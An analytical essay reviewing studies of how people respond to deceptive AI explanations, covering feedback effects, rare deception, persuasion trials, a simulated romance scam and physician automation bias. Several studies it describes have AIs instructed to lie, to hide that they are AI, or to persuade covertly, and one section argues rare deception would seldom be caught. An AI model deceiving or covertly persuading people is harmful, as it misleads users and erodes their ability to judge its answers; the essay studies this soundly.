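Jones and colleagues conclude that people need timely feedback to avoid being misled by a consistently wrong AI. Their data support this, but in Experiment 3 feedback also made people more likely to be misled by an AI that had always been right until then. Both AIs argued for a false answer in the final conversation. Feedback lowered the share of people who adopted that answer from 48% to 21% when the AI had always been wrong, and raised it from 38% to 67% when the AI had always been right. Averaged over the two AIs, the share was 44% with feedback and 43% without it.

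Feedback therefore led people to judge the advisor by its past behavior, rather than making them more resistant to deception in general. This protected them from a habitual deceiver but made them more vulnerable to an advisor that began deceiving them after being honest. With about 50 people in each group, both changes are close to three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be noise.

This also complicates another of their conclusions, that trust in AI "starts high and is lost rather than gained". Much of the evidence fits that conclusion. In Experiment 4, people adopted the AI's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any track record, so deference had little room to increase. But in Experiment 3, where there was more room, a confirmed record of correct answers seems to have increased deference considerably. In an additional analysis of Experiment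 4, which compared conversations where the AI was equally likely to be right, deference also rose, from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), though this result became uncertain with a broader comparison group.

The AI's track record mattered even for the participants in Experiment 3 who saw only a one-line hint. Among those given feedback, 25% adopted the final hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. This effect was not significantly smaller than in full conversations. Participants seem to have learned how well the AI's answer predicted the correct one, which is close to what Brunswik meant by the validity of a cue, rather than formed a relationship with a helpful partner.

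A good record did not significantly increase how often people followed human advisors. In Experiment 4, people adopted a human advisor's final answer 51% of the time if the advisor had been correct before, and 45% of the time if the advisor had been correct only half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors often knew too little to explain even a correct answer well, so their arguments undermined their record. An AI can give a fluent explanation whether its answer is right or wrong.

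### Error or intent

After the conversations in Experiment 1, participants rated how often the advisor had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average ratings were higher for advisors that had been wrong more often: 3.0 for the AI that had been right in the first four conversations, 4.6 for the one that had been right in half and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong. Participants also rated how likely it was that the advisor had made honest mistakes and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead. For the AI that had always been wrong, these ratings were 5.7 and 5.9. The two ratings were also nearly equal for each of the other AIs.

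Participants knew that something was wrong but couldn't say what. The AI had instructions to persuade them of false answers and permission to lie. This matters because an AI that is merely ignorant about physics may still be useful for recipes, while the answers of one that is working against the user are suspect on other subjects too. If an AI lies consistently, the safest response on a two-option question is to choose the opposite of its answer.

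Participants probably could not have done much better on this evidence. An AI that guessed between two answers would be wrong four times in a row once in 16 attempts, and one that shared a common misconception could do so more often. People may still pick up some signs of deception from how an AI argues for its answer. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong AI as more deceptive after conversations, but not after bare hints.

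Noticing signs that the AI was unreliable didn't protect participants much. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still adopted its final answer 61% of the time. In Experiment 2, when the AI disagreed with participants during the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Although they had resisted many of the false answers, by the final question they deferred to both AIs equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a study of 77 people who used a language model with planted misinformation for quizzes, summaries and trip planning. The people who overrelied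 on the model most sometimes hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

### Whether true claims persuade more

These experiments also provide evidence on whether deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. Danry and colleagues reported that they are. Jones and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and their results are mixed.

In the final conversations of Experiment 1, people adopted false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76%, but the difference was not significant. Experiment 2 also found no significant difference. In Experiment 4, true answers succeeded more often overall, but most of the effect came from the human advisors, who succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones (p = 0.060).

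Jones and colleagues combined the first and final conversations from all four experiments, where the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its record. People adopted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 71% (p = 0.011). Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident in the right answer, as the earlier estimates by confidence level showed. The advantage also seems to depend on conversation. During the first four questions of Experiment 3, participants without feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones when they could talk to the AI, but 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones when they received only a hint.

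Part of the advantage of true answers arose because the AI sometimes abandoned its assigned position. It did so in 8.0% of the conversations in which it was defending a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 in which it was defending a true one. Without these concessions, the combined advantage was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.053). Excluding them is not entirely fair, since an AI may concede because the participant has exposed a flaw in its case. But the protection that concessions give participants may not last. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded, while GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

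The advantage may also depend less on truth than on what the model would say by default. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could answer these questions correctly, so when they were told to defend a false answer, they also had to argue against what they would normally say. A model that has learned a falsehood might defend it better. Even so, these experiments don't support a general advantage for deceptive explanations.

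### How far this resembles everyday use

Jones and colleagues think that their conditions without feedback may resemble much of everyday use. People mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The consequences of bad advice on money, diet or careers may take years to appear. A rejected job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's suggestions, and questions about history or politics may never get a decisive answer.

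That is persuasive for questions of this kind, though some everyday feedback is quick and clear, such as when a buggy program fails to run. Much of what people do find out falls between the two conditions of the experiments, because it comes late, is incomplete, or comes from a source they don't fully trust. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that participants had no financial incentive for accuracy and that five short conversations in one session may not resemble hundreds over several months. They leave open whether their results overstate or understate how persuasive AI is in realistic situations.

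The larger difference from everyday use is that the AI in Experiment 2 was wrong on every question. People stop using a chatbot that is always wrong, at least if they can tell. The participants who kept deferring to this one may have expected it to be right because they were used to chatbots that usually are.

### When following the AI makes sense

Experiments on deceptive explanations often make the AI wrong about half the time, which lets researchers compare responses to right and wrong answers more precisely. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they would need about five times as many judgements for the same precision. But the error rate also changes how a sensible participant should respond to the AI.

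Take someone who answers 60% of a set of questions correctly without help. Suppose this person follows the AI on a share *f* of the questions, chosen at random, and that the AI is right with probability *p*. Then

accuracy = *fp* + 0.6(1 − *f*)

| Share of answers followed | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 77.5% | 55% |
| All | 95% | 50% |

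Always following the first AI raises accuracy by 35 percentage points, while always following the second lowers it by 10. Because of this frequency problem, we can't judge whether a rate of deference is good or bad without knowing how often the AI is right and how well the person would do alone.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who follows whichever source, the AI or the person's own judgement, has the higher expected payoff given the information available. It also calculates the best result people could have achieved by following the AI as often as they actually did, but in the cases where its expected advantage was largest. People can therefore lose by following the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.

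Which answers people reject matters much more when the AI is often wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they reject. By the same reasoning, a person who rejects 10% of the answers on two-option questions will be correct 40% to 60% of the time if the AI is right half the time, and 85% to 95% of the time if the AI is right 95% of the time. In the second case, even a person who rejects every error also rejects an equal number of correct answers, and so does no better than someone who accepts everything.

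A safeguard can therefore look helpful in an experiment and do harm outside it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants who saw probabilities instead of explanations were 21.3 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and 8.4 points less accurate when it was right. If these differences stayed the same, showing probabilities instead of explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points with an AI that is wrong half the time and lower it by about 7 points with one that is wrong 5% of the time. The gains and losses would cancel out at an error rate of about 28%. In practice the differences would probably change, because a more reliable AI would display higher probabilities and people would agree with it more.

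How often an AI is wrong may also affect whether people accept a particular wrong answer, but apparently only if they learn of its errors. In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, where participants received feedback, 96% adopted a false final answer from an AI that had been right every time, compared with 71% for one that had been right half the time. These groups had only 24 and 21 people. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the two AIs were almost equally persuasive. Participants in the headline experiment received no feedback either, so the AI's high error rate probably had little effect on how much each deceptive explanation changed their beliefs. It would have had more effect when they already knew whether a headline was true.

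### Rare deception

An AI set up to deceive could mislead on only one subject, or once in a thousand answers, rather than half the time. People would probably miss this, because they would have fewer chances to catch a false answer and each correct answer they confirmed would give them another reason to trust the next one.

The closest evidence comes from conversations in those same experiments in which the AI argued for a false answer after four correct ones. Among participants who had seen feedback on the earlier answers, 96% of those who were unsure of their own answer adopted the false one, as did 67% of those who were confident and correct. One lie in five conversations is still far more frequent than in the cases that matter here, and the experiments measured whether people adopted the false answer, not whether they noticed anything odd.

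Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, examined how quickly people revise their opinion of an AI. They had 240 people do grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed for each task. Participants could accept each output or do the work themselves, and their choice depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI to be. As they gained experience, their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

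A simple version of that rule treats a person's opinion of the AI as if it came from *s* correct answers and *w* wrong ones. The expected accuracy is then *s*/(*s* + *w*), and each further error, including an exposed lie, adds one to *w*. Someone whose opinion is equivalent to 19 correct answers and one wrong one expects 95% accuracy. After one more error, this should fall to 19/21, or 90.5%, or to 92.7% if the person adjusts only half as much. If months of use have made the opinion equivalent to 190 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, one more error should lower it only to 94.5%, or to about 94.8% with half the adjustment. One discovered lie would hardly affect such a person's trust, which is the right response to an accidental slip but not to deception. People's difficulty in telling error from intent therefore matters more when deception is rare.

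Trust also carried over from one task to the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with expectations 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. People who find an AI dependable for grammar could therefore place some undeserved trust in it on medicine or politics.

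Other evidence suggests that people overreact to errors once they see them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes an experiment with a simulated aid that indicated whether a soldier was present. After participants saw the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions, but their reliance increased again if they were told why it might err. A rare lie, if exposed, could therefore do lasting damage to an AI's reputation, though a plausible excuse might repair much of it.

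Both patterns depend on users discovering the error. If, to take invented figures, a chatbot deceived its user in one answer out of a hundred and the user independently found out the truth about one answer in twenty, the user would discover one deception for every 2,000 answers, on average. People also judge a system's accuracy more easily when its errors are consistent and follow a simple pattern, according to *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*. By that reasoning, a chatbot that always misled people about one company would be easier to catch than one that lied at random, provided that its users knew something about the company.

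Testing rare deception directly would require a very large experiment. Biswas and colleagues collected 7,200 judgements, 30 from each participant. If an AI deceived people in one of every hundred answers, an experiment of that size would include only 72 deceptive explanations, and about three quarters of the participants would never see one.

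## Studies closer to everyday use

Even with a bonus or a search engine, participants do a laboratory task because a researcher asked them to. Some recent studies move further from the laboratory. Researchers have let people chat with an undisclosed AI for a week, asked participants to give away real money, watched doctors decide whether to consult a faulty chatbot, and analysed conversations that people started for their own purposes. None of these studies compares deceptive explanations with honest ones in ordinary use, but each shows what happens without some laboratory conditions.

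### People who never see the message

Forced exposure guarantees that every participant in an experiment sees the AI's message. Outside the laboratory, a message may never reach a person, the person may scroll past it, or the person may never ask the question that would have produced it. If a share *e* of a population takes in the message, and it moves those people by *t* points on average, then

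average effect on the population = *e* × *t*

When exposure is forced, every participant sees the explanation, so *e* is 1. Anyone applying a laboratory result to a whole population must therefore multiply it by that population's actual *e*.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, studied both parts of this formula for political persuasion. In their first experiment, 5,198 people from Prolific chatted with an AI that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a teacher make the same case on video, or watched an unrelated video. The AI and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Even when they offered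 a dollar for a conversation, showing the advertisement to 8,253 people led to only 73 conversations in which the user sent more than one message. If those conversations had the same lasting effect as the ones on Prolific, average support among everyone who saw the advertisement would rise by about 0.04 points.

People can also see a message without paying attention to it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey experiment's effect would remain if the message were a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. By the median estimate, the lasting effect of 5 points would shrink to 0.7 points, and the full range of estimates gives 0.05 to 3 points. Since the advertisements play in full, the experts presumably expected a smaller effect mostly because viewers at home look away or care less than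 participants who were told to watch carefully.

These are guesses by a dozen people, and the highest was sixty times the lowest. They were about video advertisements, and nobody checked them against an actual campaign. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that experts are overconfident about what persuades people. Taking 14% of the effects in the headline experiment would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the real-world effect of deceptive explanations.

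The choice of guess also determines one of the paper's main results. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, and estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for a chatbot. With the median answer, the same formula gives about $7 for advertisements, far less than for the chatbot. The researchers describe 1% as conservative, but that is true only for advertisements. For the chatbot, they counted the cost of recruiting people and assumed that its full laboratory effect would carry over.

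Exposure may be much less of a problem for the chatbots people already use, because users have asked a question and are waiting for the answer, whereas an advertiser has to interrupt people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of people would ask a chatbot about a certain rumour. A deceptive explanation would persuade 40% of them, because they have no settled view, but only 10% of everyone else if they had to read it. In an experiment that made everyone read the explanation, it would persuade 16% of people. In ordinary use, only those who asked would see it, so it would persuade 40% of them and 8% of the population. The laboratory figure would therefore be too low for users and too high for the public.

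However, people who choose to talk to a chatbot aren't always easier to persuade. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the paid participants from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people recruited through Meta. How much to discount laboratory effects depends on the setting. If a campaign has to draw people to its own chatbot, nearly all of them will drop out before using it. If a platform attaches AI verdicts to posts, many users will scroll past without reading them. But people who get a false answer from a chatbot they consult every day will usually read it.

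### A week with an undisclosed AI

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the trust-building part of such a scam. They told participants that the study was about how relationships form online and involved chatting with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One was an AI instructed to deny being one. A program split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors and delayed its replies. The other partner was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks and, on the last day, asked the participant to install a harmless app.

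The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

This study removes several laboratory features. The AI had no assistant role, the contact lasted a week, people used an ordinary messaging app, and the outcome was an action rather than a rating. But the researchers chose the partners and told participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction prevents them from measuring whether an AI could keep a stranger's attention. Participants may also have assumed that a partner they met through a university study would not recommend anything dangerous.

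The difference in compliance is uncertain. Only 22 people completed the study, so the percentages correspond to about ten installations for the AI and four for the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. If everyone who obeyed the human had also obeyed the AI, an exact test for paired answers would give p = 0.03. If just one person had obeyed only the human, p would be 0.07. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which some participants may have found more useful. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew. Counting them as refusals would lower the rates to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

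The study is relevant to deceptive explanations mainly because it shows that people can trust an AI that no researcher has presented as a reliable tool. It doesn't measure the difference between deceptive and honest explanations, because the lie was about who the partner was and nobody had to judge whether a claim was true. The human partners were not professional scammers, so the comparison may make the AI look better than it would against professionals.

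### Donations and signatures

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion with a decision that cost participants money, rather than a rating on a slider. After a text conversation, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 study bonus to give to Save the Children. Some had talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6, some to professional fundraisers, and the rest to an AI about a neutral subject. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

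The use of money and the absence of an AI label make this more realistic than asking for a rating. But participants had only just received the money from the researchers, and those who wanted to look generous could do so by giving a few pence. They were also paid about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted ten minutes, and few people would talk that long with a stranger who wanted a donation.

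About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of the first conversation. In three related experiments on political attitudes, the AI's immediate effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months. The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants trying to please them. That is reasonable for the part that lasted, about a seventh of the effect, but the rest could have been either sincere belief that faded or an attempt to please the researchers that ended with the session.

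The researchers didn't instruct these AIs to argue for falsehoods, but some of the AIs' claims were inaccurate. In the attitude experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). These results give little support to the idea that falsehoods persuade better than truths, and even less to the idea that people notice them. However, the researchers didn't randomize accuracy, and a false detail in an argument about policy is different from a whole explanation that leads to a false conclusion.

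In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, a second team with several of the same members (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The researchers told the AI to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. These experiments again measured behaviour instead of ratings, but participants were still paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes little effort.

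The researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced, either across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (r = 0.05) or across eight persuasion strategies in the second (r = 0.18). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of the eight strategies for winning signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

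The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show that changing someone's mind has no effect on what they do. They also rest on so few points that, by the standard formula, the first experiment is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, and the second with one of nearly 0.8. Even so, the results weaken the case for inferring behavior from slider ratings. Deceptive explanations may move ratings further than honest ones without having more influence on whether people share a story, take a medicine or vote.

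### Doctors and planted errors

Professionals use AI on material they know, and they are normally responsible for the result. In the trial that NEJM Clinician summarized, errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions lowered the diagnostic scores of physicians with AI training, even though consulting ChatGPT was optional. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place at several medical institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

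Because consulting ChatGPT was optional, this result is more useful than one from forced exposure. The researchers compared everyone who could have seen flawed suggestions with everyone who could have seen sound ones, including the roughly 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT, so the difference corresponds to *e* × *t* rather than *t* alone. The trial also used trained participants rather than lay people. But the cases were still invented, so a wrong diagnosis couldn't harm a patient or be revealed by a colleague or test result.

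A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases, with serious errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers had derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the ratings, but the ratings seem the likelier cause because they pointed to particular errors.

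The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with these suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
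|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy fell by almost 37 points even among the most experienced readers. These drops combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they don't show how much worse readers did with a wrong suggestion than they would have done alone. The review warns against applying the figures to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The suggestions were also categories given without reasons, so the experiment measured deference to a verdict, not to an explanation.

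*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations. To check whether physicians had copied the AI's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish their notes from those of physicians who had worked without the AI. The classifier did no better than chance (p = 0.81), and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests, treatment or two other areas. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the AI's output.

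That conclusion is too strong. If an AI usually reaches the same diagnosis as the physician, their notes will look alike whether the physician thinks independently or copies everything. Deference can be seen only when the AI is wrong, and the researchers don't mention planting any errors. Doing so would be hard to justify, since a real patient could receive the wrong treatment. The medical trials that did plant errors used invented patients, so neither kind of trial shows what happens when an AI misleads a doctor treating a real patient.

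### What chat logs record

Chat logs come from people who brought their own questions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed a large collection of conversations that users had shared publicly and another of ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent. They used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. A reply counted as checking if the user asked for a source, reasons or confirmation, and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or proposed a different one. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

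Users therefore question chatbots fairly often, but the 28.7% can't be compared with the rejection rates in experiments. Biswas and Lin didn't determine whether the answers were true, so a user who wrongly disputed a correct answer counts the same as one who caught an error. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges that the model found, but nobody estimated how many it had missed.

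The figure could be too low for ordinary use because it leaves out the last answer in every conversation, which has no reply after it. A user who doubts an answer might leave at that point to look elsewhere. The figure could also be too high, because people may be more likely to share a conversation publicly if they caught the chatbot in a mistake. The rate was 30.3% in the shared conversations and 25.2% in the other collection.

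The logs that Biswas and Lin used also can't record what people do outside the chat. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the most common ways of checking a chatbot's answer were looking for more information online, reading the sources it gave and seeing what other internet users had written. Respondents said they double-check answers to a moderate degree (an average agreement of 3.41, where about 3 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing), but people may overstate how careful they are.

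Users who check an answer within the chat often have little to check it against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The records may have lost some sources that users saw on screen. Asking "Are you sure?" prompts the same system that produced the claim, and if that system has instructions to deceive, it may generate more arguments for the claim.

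Even a complete log would lack the comparison that an experiment provides. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a supplement improves sleep, gets a false but convincing yes, and then asks which brand to buy. The log shows that she accepted the claim, but not whether she already believed it or would have found it on a shop's website without the chatbot. The AI's effect is the difference between what she believes now and what she would have believed without it, and the log can only contain evidence of the first.

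Comparing users who received false answers with users who received true ones doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups asked different questions. An AI company could solve part of it by randomly varying something harmless, such as whether answers include links, and tracking what users do next. Doing the same with deceptive explanations would require deceiving its customers.

### Deception without consent

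Researchers who want to mislead people normally need an ethics board's approval, the participants' consent and a debriefing afterwards, and each of these makes a study less realistic. The board that approved the romance-scam study let the researchers hide the AI's identity only if they monitored participants for distress, explained the deception immediately at the end and kept the request to participants harmless. It would be more realistic to have an AI give strangers false medical advice for months without telling them, but that would be plainly unacceptable.

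Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid an artificial setting by experimenting on people who didn't know they were in a study. For several months up to early 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue against their opinions. The comments did not disclose that an AI wrote them, and in some the AI posed as a person with relevant experience, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit condemned the experiment and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

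The experiment removed pay, forced exposure and the experimenter's visible authority. Forum members publicly mark comments that change their minds, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion. But even if the results had been published, they would have been little help in comparing deceptive explanations with honest ones, because the deception concerned who was writing and the opinions at issue were often not simply true or false. People who ask to have their views challenged may also be easier to persuade than most. After the reaction, few universities are likely to approve another experiment of this kind.

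Criminals face no such restrictions. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked inside scam operations. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. The interviews show that people use AI to deceive others outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how many more victims fall for the AI's messages than would have fallen for the scammers' own.

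### An experiment to measure the gap

Since researchers can't ethically run the most realistic experiment, the best substitute is probably to vary the laboratory's features together. In a factorial experiment, every level of each feature occurs with every level of the others. Four features with two levels each would do:

- The explanation is deceptive or honest.
- Participants earn flat pay or a substantial bonus for correct answers.
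- They may search the web freely or may not look anything up.
- They hear nothing about the AI's reliability or receive a true figure for its accuracy.

This makes 16 versions, and researchers would assign people to them at random. The version with flat pay, no search and no accuracy figure resembles the usual laboratory task. The interactions are the important results because they would show how much each feature changes the difference between the effects of deceptive and honest explanations. They would also show whether a bonus matters more when people can search.

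Interactions require large samples. Let *N* be the number of people, each making one judgement, and σ the standard deviation of their answers. To compare deceptive with honest explanations, researchers set one half of the sample against the other, and the standard error of the difference is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

To find out whether a bonus changes that difference, they have to calculate it separately for people with and without the bonus and then subtract one result from the other. This uses four groups of *N*/4, so the standard error is

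√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error must also be halved, which takes four times as many people again, or 16 times the sample needed for the main effect.

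The table applies this to acceptance rates near 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Effect to detect | Size | Judgements, one per person |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive-honest difference | 10 points | 780 |
| Change in that difference from one feature | 10 points | 3,100 |
| Change in that difference from one feature | 5 points | 12,500 |
| Extra change when two features occur together | 5 points | 50,000 |

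A single sample of 12,500 would be enough to test all three features, because every participant contributes to every comparison. An experiment that large is possible, since the petition experiments had more participants. An experiment with 800 people could easily find a 10-point advantage for deceptive explanations but no significant effect of search on that advantage, even if search cut it in half.

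Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each one judge several claims. If each person judged 20 claims, half with deceptive explanations, 12,500 judgements would take about 630 people. This is a minimum, because the difference in persuasiveness between deceptive and honest explanations varies from person to person, and judgements of the same claim tend to be similar. The experiment would also need far more than 28 headlines to support conclusions about claims in general. Participants who see ten deceptive explanations in an hour may start to notice them, especially if they can search.

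Making the AI wrong less often would help with that problem and make the accuracy figure more believable. But if only one explanation in five were deceptive, the experiment would need about 56% more judgements to reach the same precision.

A smaller experiment would give half of the participants the usual laboratory task and the other half the same task with a bonus, a search engine and an accuracy figure together. With 12,500 judgements, it could detect a 5-point change in the deceptive-honest difference between the two groups. The full factorial experiment would need four times as many judgements to compare these two conditions alone. The smaller experiment would measure the combined effect of the three features without showing which of them was responsible, and participants would still be judging claims that a researcher had chosen.
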